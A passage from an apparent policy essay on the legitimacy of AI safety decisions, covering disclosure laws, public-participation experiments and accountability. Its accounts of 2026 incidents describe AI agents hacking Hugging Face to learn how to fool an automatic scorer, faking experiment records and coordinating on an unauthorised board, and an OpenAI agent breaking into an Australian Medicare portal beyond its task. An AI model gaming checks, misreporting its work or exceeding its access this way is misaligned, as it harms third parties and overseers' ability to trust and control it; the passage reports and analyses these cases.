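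Learning about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it. But they trusted the health authorities more, and were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories, than people who had received vague reassurance. The vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

Disclosure can lower acceptance of a decision while raising trust in the decision-maker. Suppose a company admits that a new filter will block some legitimate security work. More users may object to the filter, but they may also be more willing to believe the company the next time it describes a danger. If the company hides the problem and users find out, it may damage its reputation for honesty.

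The comparison has limits. Health authorities were not selling the vaccine, whereas an AI company profits from its models. People could also refuse the vaccine, but someone who learns that a release threshold is too lax cannot opt out of the risk. The experiments measured trust right after the message, so they do not show whether that trust would have lasted after a real side effect.

### What AI developers disclose

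In late 2026, the main public documents are safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports. Companies publish far less about how they build their models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens once people use their models. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added questions and companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

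Some disclosure is now a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of the part that outside evaluators played;
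- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

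These laws make process and evidence more visible, but they let developers set most of their own thresholds. In California, incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusual amount of disclosure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and two more reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from investigators at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

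Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test that included impossible tasks and had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

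OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps in this data, and OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

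Wijk and colleagues changed the public account of why the attack happened. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as their findings, mentions both the search for solutions and the attempts to satisfy the scorer.

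The table shows how far the investigators could get.

| Question | What the investigators found | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Some activity missing from the records |
| Which models were responsible? | An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% | How the research model behaves in other tests, because they could not use it |
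| Why did the agents do it? | Impossible tasks led them to look for ways to cheat, and they shared what they learned | How the behaviour arose in training |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Little, because nearly all their data came from 7 July or later | Earlier events in training, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | Nothing, because the question was outside their remit | The planned safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation |

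Many of these gaps came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. OpenAI could accurately state that their work had informed its analysis, but this did not mean that they endorsed it. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

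Other gaps came from the evidence. The transcripts were too long to analyse without AI, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Its summaries contained errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts also contained small entries that the agents had faked as experiments.

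Hugging Face's account was valuable because the company could examine its own systems without OpenAI's permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face's account was slightly shorter than OpenAI's 37-page report but included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text and omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled that gap by reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

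OpenAI disclosed facts that made it look bad. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The press concentrated on these signals, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

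OpenAI's technical report includes the alert of 27 June, but the 16-event timeline in its shorter public summary does not. Someone who relied on that timeline would have missed one of the most damaging facts. Outsiders also cannot independently check whether OpenAI overlooked other signals that it did not report.

The effect of all this on public trust is unknown. Polls from the autumn of 2026 cannot separate reactions to the reports from reactions to the break-in, and most respondents had probably read neither report.

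It is also unclear whether California's law would require a company to report an incident like this one. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents faked records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

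METR wants future investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder, it has asked for them to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Those experiments would address where the behaviour came from, which this investigation could not examine.

### Dangerous details and trusted reviewers

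Some information is dangerous to publish. If a developer listed the questions about biological weapons that its filter fails to catch, the list would help the people the filter is meant to stop. If it published the level of suspicious activity that triggers an investigation, a careful criminal could stay just below it.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of reason applies. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. OpenAI gave the same reason for withholding details of how it had trained and used the research model. Yet its own report included considerable technical detail about the security flaws the agents had used. This suggests that the company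 was guarding its research methods more closely than information about the attack.

Delaying publication can solve part of the problem. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its report. Security researchers commonly do this so that the maker can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Delay works less well for knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, because no repair will make it safe to publish.

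A company can also mark what it has left out. SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security. They must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an official could later ask to see it.

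Another option is to show the sensitive material to a trusted reviewer, who publishes conclusions without the details. The METR and Redwood report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This gives the public a judgement about material it cannot see, which matters more here than in König and colleagues' experiments, where participants could take the performance figures as given.

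Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. De Fine Licht's finding about cues suggests that an outside endorsement could raise trust, but also that it could raise trust more than the review justifies. People who hear that independent experts investigated OpenAI may assume that the experts examined everything. Wijk and colleagues explained at length what they had not examined, but most people will never read that part.

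The reviewer may also depend on the company. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits on OpenAI's models for their analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Confidential reporting to a public body, as SB 53 requires for critical incidents, does not depend on an invitation from the company, but it leaves the public with even less to read.

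## Inclusion: who is heard and whether it changes the decision

Disclosure lets people judge a decision but gives them no part in making it. To include them, a company or government has to ask for their views (voice) and act on what it hears (uptake). Since 2023, AI companies have offered the public a fair amount of voice but much less uptake. Experiments suggest that people care whether a consultation influences the decision, even when they have only read about it.

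### The steps of a participation process

Suppose that an AI developer wants public advice on a release threshold for models that know a great deal about biology. It has to settle five things:

- Who takes part. An open invitation attracts people with strong views and free time. A mini-public, a group drawn by lot to resemble the population, avoids this, but someone still has to choose the population. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it.
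- Who frames the question. "How should the model answer questions about viruses?" takes the release for granted, and "Should anyone release this model?" does not. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which AI practitioners described quick consultations on narrow points, with little public involvement in setting the agenda.
- What participants learn. Members of a mini-public normally hear from experts before they discuss the issue. Whoever picks the experts can influence the result, and a developer can't safely show strangers everything it knows about a dangerous capability.
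- How the organisers combine the views. They can count votes, look for agreement between opposing camps, or ask the group to write a joint recommendation.
- What the decision-maker must do with the result. It may have to follow the advice, explain any departure from it, or do nothing at all.

The method of combining views can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 percent of participants favour open access to AI and 40 percent favour caution. A proposal to release the model at once has the support of 90 percent of the open-access camp and 10 percent of the cautious camp. A proposal to start with hospitals has 55 percent support in both camps. Immediate release wins a simple count, with 58 percent of all participants against 55 percent. Polis, an online tool that several AI projects have used, can instead score a proposal by multiplying its support in each camp, which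 gives 0.09 for immediate release and about 0.30 for starting with hospitals. This method favours proposals with support in both camps, but it also lets a small camp block something that most people want.

### How onlookers react when others are heard

Hardly anyone affected by an AI model will take part in a consultation about it. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied how people respond to seeing others consulted, which they call group voice. They ran three experiments on carbon capture and storage with students at Leiden University.

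In one study, 40 students read about a board that advised the Dutch government on the technology. Some read that the board had heard both environmental groups and industry, and others that it had heard neither. According to Terwel, average acceptance of the board's advice on a seven-point scale was 5.62 in the first group and 4.61 in the second. Average trust in the board was also higher in the first group, at 4.71 against 3.82. The students rated their trust before they learned what the board had advised, so the advice itself could not have caused that difference.

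Terwel argues that onlookers, who gain neither influence over the outcome nor a sign of personal respect, use the procedure to judge whether the decision-maker deserves their trust. The data fit this explanation, because much of the link between procedure and acceptance disappeared once he accounted for trust.

A second experiment, with 80 students, added cases in which the board consulted only one side. Acceptance was 5.54 when the board had heard both sides, 4.59 when it had heard only environmental groups, and 4.54 when it had heard only industry. The Dutch public trusted environmental groups more than industry, yet hearing only those groups led to about the same acceptance as hearing only industry. An AI company that consults only safety researchers could likewise gain as little acceptance as one that consults only its business customers.

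The last experiment is the closest to a public consultation on AI. The board heard from interest groups in every version, and in some it also asked Leiden University to survey a sample of the Dutch population. Half of the 83 students had first read about carbon capture, and the other half about the Dutch climate. Surveying the public raised acceptance from 4.68 to 5.67 among students who had read about carbon capture, but made no real difference among the others (5.20 and 5.25). If the same holds for release thresholds, which few people have heard of, most of the public may not care whether a company consults on them.

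These effects are surprisingly large. One point on a seven-point scale is about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the Swedish experiments, where changes in procedure moved acceptance by only about 0.04 on average. Small samples can exaggerate an effect. The Leiden students also had no strong feelings about carbon capture and had nothing to lose. Terwel suggests that people's own preferences may matter more on issues they care about. His results are therefore a better guide to obscure technical decisions than to the withdrawal of a tool that people use every day.

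*Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, a Belgian survey experiment with citizens and company leaders, similarly suggests that the way a regulator consults affects acceptance of its decision indirectly, through people's acceptance of the procedure. Among company leaders, predicted acceptance of the decision was 0.47 for those who rated the procedure lowest and 0.88 for those who rated it highest. Some of that gap may reflect how much they liked the decision.

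### What happens when the advice is ignored

Letting people speak can have some value even if it doesn't change the decision. Terwel describes a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues in which some people could speak before the authority decided, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, and those who never spoke thought it least fair.

Those people knew they were too late to influence anything. Inviting people to speak before a decision raises their expectations, which the decision-maker can then disappoint. In an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, one person divided $20 with another and always kept $17. Participants who had been able to say something first were less satisfied with the division, and thought the divider less fair, than those who had not. *Perceptions of pseudovoice*, on the Leiden Psychology Blog, calls this kind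 of offer "pseudovoice" and gives the example of Dutch referendums whose results the government could easily ignore.

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) tested the same idea on people who had not taken part. They recruited 3,102 people from an online panel in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Some read a newspaper-style article about a mini-public of 50 citizens, drawn by lot, who had heard experts and recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport. Depending on the version, the regional government then adopted both recommendations, one of them, or neither. Other participants read that the government had made the decision without a mini-public.

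When the government followed both recommendations, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it decided alone, and their acceptance was 0.45 points higher. When it followed neither, fairness was 0.64 points lower than when it decided alone, acceptance was 0.53 points lower, and trust in the government was about a quarter of a point lower.

All the articles about the mini-public said that its advice was not binding, so that disclaimer did not protect the government when it rejected the advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere did not test whether a good explanation for the rejection would have helped.

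Following half of the advice also seemed to reduce support slightly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with the government deciding alone, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this comparison as exploratory. This is worrying because governments often adopt only part of what a mini-public recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics in which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In a Spanish study of 39 participation processes of various kinds, only about one in ten had all their recommendations implemented.

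*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an Irish experiment in which 1,309 people were given a fictional decision that always went against their own preference. Involving a mini-public made them see the process as fairer and accept the decision more readily, but largely when the decision followed the mini-public's recommendation. Ignoring the recommendation removed most of this benefit, whereas ignoring a mini-public in Flanders left the government worse off. In the Irish experiment, it made no difference whether politicians or voters in a referendum had overturned the recommendation.

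The Flemish panel overrepresented older, male and highly educated people, and both experiments used hypothetical decisions about ordinary public policy. Still, the results suggest that an AI company that has already settled on a launch date is likely to lose trust if it asks the public whether to launch. It would do better to ask about something it is still willing to change.

### Whether mini-publics persuade people outside them

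A mini-public can also affect acceptance by changing what people want. If its report convinces users that a restriction is sensible, they no longer feel they have lost. Már and Gastil (2021) found that mini-publics could sway American voters and improve their knowledge more than a conventional voter pamphlet did. These effects depended little on how much the voters trusted the mini-public.

Details of the mini-public's design had much less effect. Telling voters how it worked did not make it seem more legitimate, and one result suggests that learning about its balanced partisan testimony lowered trust. A company or regulator that wants to persuade the public might therefore focus on the panel's arguments and put the selection procedure in an appendix.

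Mini-publics may also appeal to people whom other fair procedures don't persuade. In the Irish experiment, the gains in perceived legitimacy came from people with low political trust. Similarly, the Japanese study *Important factors for public acceptance of the final disposal of contaminated soil*, on waste from the Fukushima nuclear accident, found that respondents preferred a process in which residents could influence the decision to one imposed from above. This preference was stronger among those who saw the risk as high or distrusted the environment ministry.

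This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that voice has less effect on people who have already made up their minds about an authority. One possible explanation is that with a mini-public, they need to trust only a group of people like themselves, not the authority. If so, mini-publics could be useful to AI companies that much of the public distrusts, provided that the companies follow the advice.

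### The MIT experiment: hearing from the other side

Mini-publics often have no more than 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used software to try to give a larger group some of the same experience, and measured whether people who lost a vote then found the process more legitimate.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used a two-by-two design, in which participants got both treatments, only one or neither, with between 42 and 48 people in each of the four groups.

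In one treatment, an AI system with a synthetic voice interviewed participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. The other was an interactive display that placed each interviewee on a line according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one from each end of the line and one from the middle. Each profile described the person's experiences and included recordings of their voice. On average, participants opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

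Every participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers then told each participant that every decision had gone against them. They had fixed the results to study people on the losing side, and had chosen which profiles to display so that the crowd's opinions matched the false outcome.

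The table gives the effect of seeing the display, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Effect of the display | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
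| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

An effect of 0.71 is large enough to lift an average participant above roughly three-quarters of the people who had not seen the display. The effects on compliance and on people's sense that their input mattered are less certain, and would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. People did not change their minds about the policies, so the display seems to have made losing easier to accept.

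The interview made participants feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their trust or willingness to comply. This fits the distinction between voice and uptake. One participant who was interviewed but did not see the display said a favourable result would mean the researchers had listened and an unfavourable one would mean they had not.

The two treatments also worked badly together. The researchers estimated this model:

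Outcome = b₀ + b₁ × interview + b₂ × display + b₃ × (interview × display) + controls

The 0.71 figure for trust is b₂, the effect of the display on people who had not been interviewed. For those who had, the effect is b₂ + b₃. Since b₃ was −0.53, that is only about 0.18, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero in groups of this size. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and so took the loss harder. The groups may instead have differed from the start, because the interviewed participants had come back after an earlier session and the rest were new recruits. In either case, the display seems to have raised trust less among the interviewed participants, who had contributed more, and a company that consults its users would have good reason to worry about them.

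The comparison groups saw little more than the result and a brief justification, so some of the benefit may have come from learning how opinion was divided, a form of transparency, rather than from hearing anyone's story. The study could not separate the two effects. It also relied on paid online participants, who answered soon after the vote and did not have to live with any of the decisions.

None of the topics concerned AI. Most adults have experience with wages and hiring, but almost nobody has experience with a release threshold. The method looks better suited to restrictions that users notice. For example, a programmer whose security work is blocked by a filter and a hospital manager who has been through a cyberattack could hear from each other.

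The experiment also shows how easily a company could abuse the method. Participants came to trust a vote whose result the researchers had decided in advance, partly because they heard real voices from a slanted selection of people. A few participants interviewed afterwards had suspected that the percentages were false. Others wanted independent oversight or a better reason than "the majority supported it".

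### How much power public-input exercises have handed over

Several AI companies and public bodies have asked outsiders how AI should behave. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for comparing such exercises by the power they transfer. Applied to a release threshold, their Democracy Levels would work like this:

- L0: the company sets the threshold alone.
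- L1: a public process informs the company, which interprets the advice as it likes.
- L2: the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it in a way laid down beforehand.
- L3: the company cannot veto the rule, as long as it is feasible.
- L4: a binding process starts automatically when a certain condition is met, such as a model reaching a given capability.
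- L5: the public bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if the participants are unrepresentative or poorly informed, so they assess the quality of the process separately.

The table compares four exercises. Ovadya and colleagues rated those by Anthropic and Meta, and the other two ratings follow from their definitions.

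| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 people in the United States | Principles for a chatbot to follow | A research model, and one principle for a public model | L1 |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should advise and interact with people | The forum informed Meta's policies and products | L1 |
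| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Which of several chatbot answers they preferred, and why | Some of the company's rules for its models | L1 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–25 | About 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others | What developers should do to comply with the AI Act | The text of the code, over several drafts | L1 at most |

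None of them put a decision to release or pause a particular model before the public.

Anthropic's project is now mainly of historical interest. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis. Anthropic merged similar statements, reworded some, and trained an experimental model on the result. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the company later used one clause in training a model it released. They add that the project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles in advance.

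In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams developing democratic methods for setting AI rules. In 2025 it went further by surveying people and comparing their answers with its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. It reported that people mostly agreed with the document and that it had made changes in response to disagreements. The survey did influence the document, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

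The EU code came closest to an AI safety decision. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote it, took comments from the participants on each draft, and published the final version in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define how much systemic risk they will accept and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The participants influenced the rules for release decisions, although developers set much of the standard themselves.

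During the drafting of the code, campaign groups complained that the big developers had separate workshops with the experts. These meetings had a practical justification, since the developers would have to carry out the code. But in Terwel's second experiment, unequal access reduced trust whichever side benefited, so the separate workshops may have reduced the code's legitimacy among people who knew about them.

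Citizens' panels on AI have dealt with broader questions than whether a company should launch a particular model. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss what Europe should do about AI. In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal set up a public forum on how AI agents should behave. Neither gave citizens a say over whether a particular model was launched.

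Meta's Oversight Board is the most powerful body that Ovadya and colleagues rate. They place its decisions on individual posts at L4, because these bind the company, but its advice on general policy only at L1. Meta has given binding power to a panel of appointees that was never meant to represent the public, and only an advisory role to its representative forums. This suggests that companies find it easier to give up control over single cases than over the rules.

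### Who should decide

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a short 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson objected to leaving technical experts to define safety. An engineer can estimate how often a model will help someone make a weapon, but that estimate does not settle which harms matter most or how much useful research a society should give up to prevent them. Lazar and Nelson think no group of experts should answer those questions alone.

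Johannes Himmelreich makes the opposite case in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that much of AI developers' work does not involve the kind of power that needs democratic authorisation. Where public control is appropriate, legislatures and agencies can already provide it, so new forums would largely duplicate them. Participation also takes time and money, and those burdens can fall unfairly. People who focus on one technology may also overlook more important moral problems elsewhere. He would rather make existing public administration more democratic than involve more people in more decisions about AI.

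His objection about authority is persuasive for ordinary product decisions, such as when to launch, but less so for decisions about a model that could help attackers shut down a hospital, because the patients cannot avoid the risk. Ovadya and colleagues similarly see the strongest case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Their examples include safety thresholds for release and major changes to a model on which many people depend emotionally. The withdrawal of GPT-4o fits the second example. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or run public deliberation, so they have an interest in its wider use, but their criteria are reasonable.

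Himmelreich's point about duplication depends on how well existing institutions work. Most US voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, so telling them to rely on it may not reassure them. Ovadya and colleagues add that governments move slowly and that AI's risks cross borders, so public control through one country's regulator would leave out many of the people affected.

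Another argument for leaving decisions to experts is that safety decisions are technical and sometimes urgent. When OpenAI's model reached an outside chatbot during training, staff could not have waited for 50 citizens to hear evidence over several weekends. The MIT team's AI interviewer completed more than 90 interviews in two days, so gathering opinions can be quick. But their system had no expert briefings or discussion between participants, which are the parts of a mini-public that take time.

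Urgency is a good reason to let staff stop a model without asking anyone, but a weaker reason to let them release one, because a launch can usually wait a few weeks. A company with a close competitor will disagree. The public could also take part in advance. At L4, a company would commit to a binding process before knowing which model would trigger it, and specialists would then measure whether the model had reached the agreed limit. That limit would need regular revision, because one written for one generation of models may make little sense for the next.

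Cohen and Suzor worry that even a well-run forum belongs to the company that pays for it, and that the company can leave awkward subjects off the agenda or declare a recommendation impractical. An emphasis on consensus can also hide the fact that some people were never included. Cohen and Suzor want participation, but they also want outsiders to be able to challenge a company whether or not it has invited them.

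They name three conditions for this. People need ways to organise, because a single user has little influence over a large company. Power within AI governance has to be divided, so that those who make a decision do not also judge complaints about it. And challengers need information that does not come from the company. An association of security researchers, for example, might collect cases where a filter blocked legitimate work, commission its own tests, and take the results to a body that could order the company to reconsider. People without such routes sometimes improvise, as when activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on the bonnets.

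Challenges from outside favour groups that can organise. Well-funded industries do this more easily than scattered users, and people who would be harmed by future misuse of a model do not yet know who they are. A mini-public can give such people some representation because it doesn't depend on anyone organising. Challenges also tend to come after a decision. That is soon enough to lift an unfair restriction, but it may be too late once a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people have copied them.

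## Accountability: who can question, judge and correct a decision

Challenging a safety decision achieves little unless someone has to respond. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. AI companies often explain their decisions in system cards, blog posts and interviews, but they usually choose when to do so and who the audience is, and that audience can rarely do anything if the explanation is inadequate.

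### Accountability as a relation

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out the usual model in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats accountability as a relation between an actor, such as a minister or a company, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or regulator. It has four steps:

1. The actor explains and justifies its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum questions the actor about the facts and the reasons.
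3. The forum passes judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to change course or public disgrace.

The consequences only have to be possible. A forum that hears a company's explanation and clears the company has still held it to account. If the forum had no power to impose consequences, the company was transparent about its conduct but was not held to account.

Bovens gives three reasons for accountability: it lets citizens control those who act for them, prevents abuses of power, and helps organisations learn from mistakes. These aims can conflict, since tough public questioning may satisfy citizens but lead staff to write less down.

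Another assumption of the model is that the forum knows something has happened. A parliament usually hears about a minister's mistake from the press or the opposition. But when an AI system misbehaves in a developer's test environment, often only the developer can find out.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

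OpenAI had to account for its decisions to run an agent that had reduced safeguards and could reach other people's websites, and to wait before telling anyone in Australia after it discovered the break-in.

| Step | What happened | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The forum learns of the conduct | The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded this by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September | Late |
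| The actor explains | The email described the flaw and offered a briefing. OpenAI explained the delay at a hearing in October | Late |
| The forum questions | A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer on 6 October | Worked, but without the chief executive |
| The forum judges | The committee's chair condemned OpenAI's conduct. A government review made recommendations but published no findings | Partly worked |
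| Consequences follow | OpenAI apologised and changed its procedures. The police opened no investigation and nobody imposed a penalty | No legal consequences |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to pass on what it knew. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it would have been better to share partial information. California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is 15 days from discovery, which would have been 27 August in this case, although the law might not cover this kind of break-in.

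The choice of address caused further delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government shares some of the blame, because the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. But OpenAI had better contacts. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

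The hearing gave the public information it might not otherwise have had. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, and that it had increased the share of its computing power devoted to improving alignment to a "low double-digit percentage". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The committee had little means of checking his answers, or Anthropic's statement at the same hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

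Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company, but under OpenAI's framework the chief executive makes the final decisions on safety or chooses who does.

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The government's own judgement is harder to assess. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings, so Australians can read the proposed remedies without knowing what the reviewers thought had gone wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia, which had left the warning unread for a day and a half, among the bodies that took part in the review.

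Parliament did better at holding the government to account. The minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. The documents revealed the nine-day delay and showed that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. The committee had no similar way to obtain the internal records of a company based in California.

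The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics describes the agent as having broken no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. However, this spending was voluntary, and OpenAI could stop it at any time.

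### What Australia plans to change

The government's response concentrates on the steps that failed. It plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties and test models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and HeadTopics. Legislation is due in 2027. The review advised the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker advice than some headlines suggested. The government says national standards, due by the end of 2026, will require a proper way of notifying it of incidents.

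Officials will also consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. Ordinary criminal law often depends on what somebody knew or intended, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer that no employee told it to enter. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors typically need to show only that the wrongdoing happened in the company's operations, and the company can defend itself by proving it took adequate precautions. Australia has applied the same approach to foreign bribery since 2024. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to plead ignorance.

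It is unknown whether any of this has made Australians more willing to accept OpenAI's decisions. In an August survey by JWS Research, conducted before Australians had heard about the breach, 44 percent of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. Better evidence on acceptance comes from experiments that test the elements of accountability separately.

### The right of appeal in British public services

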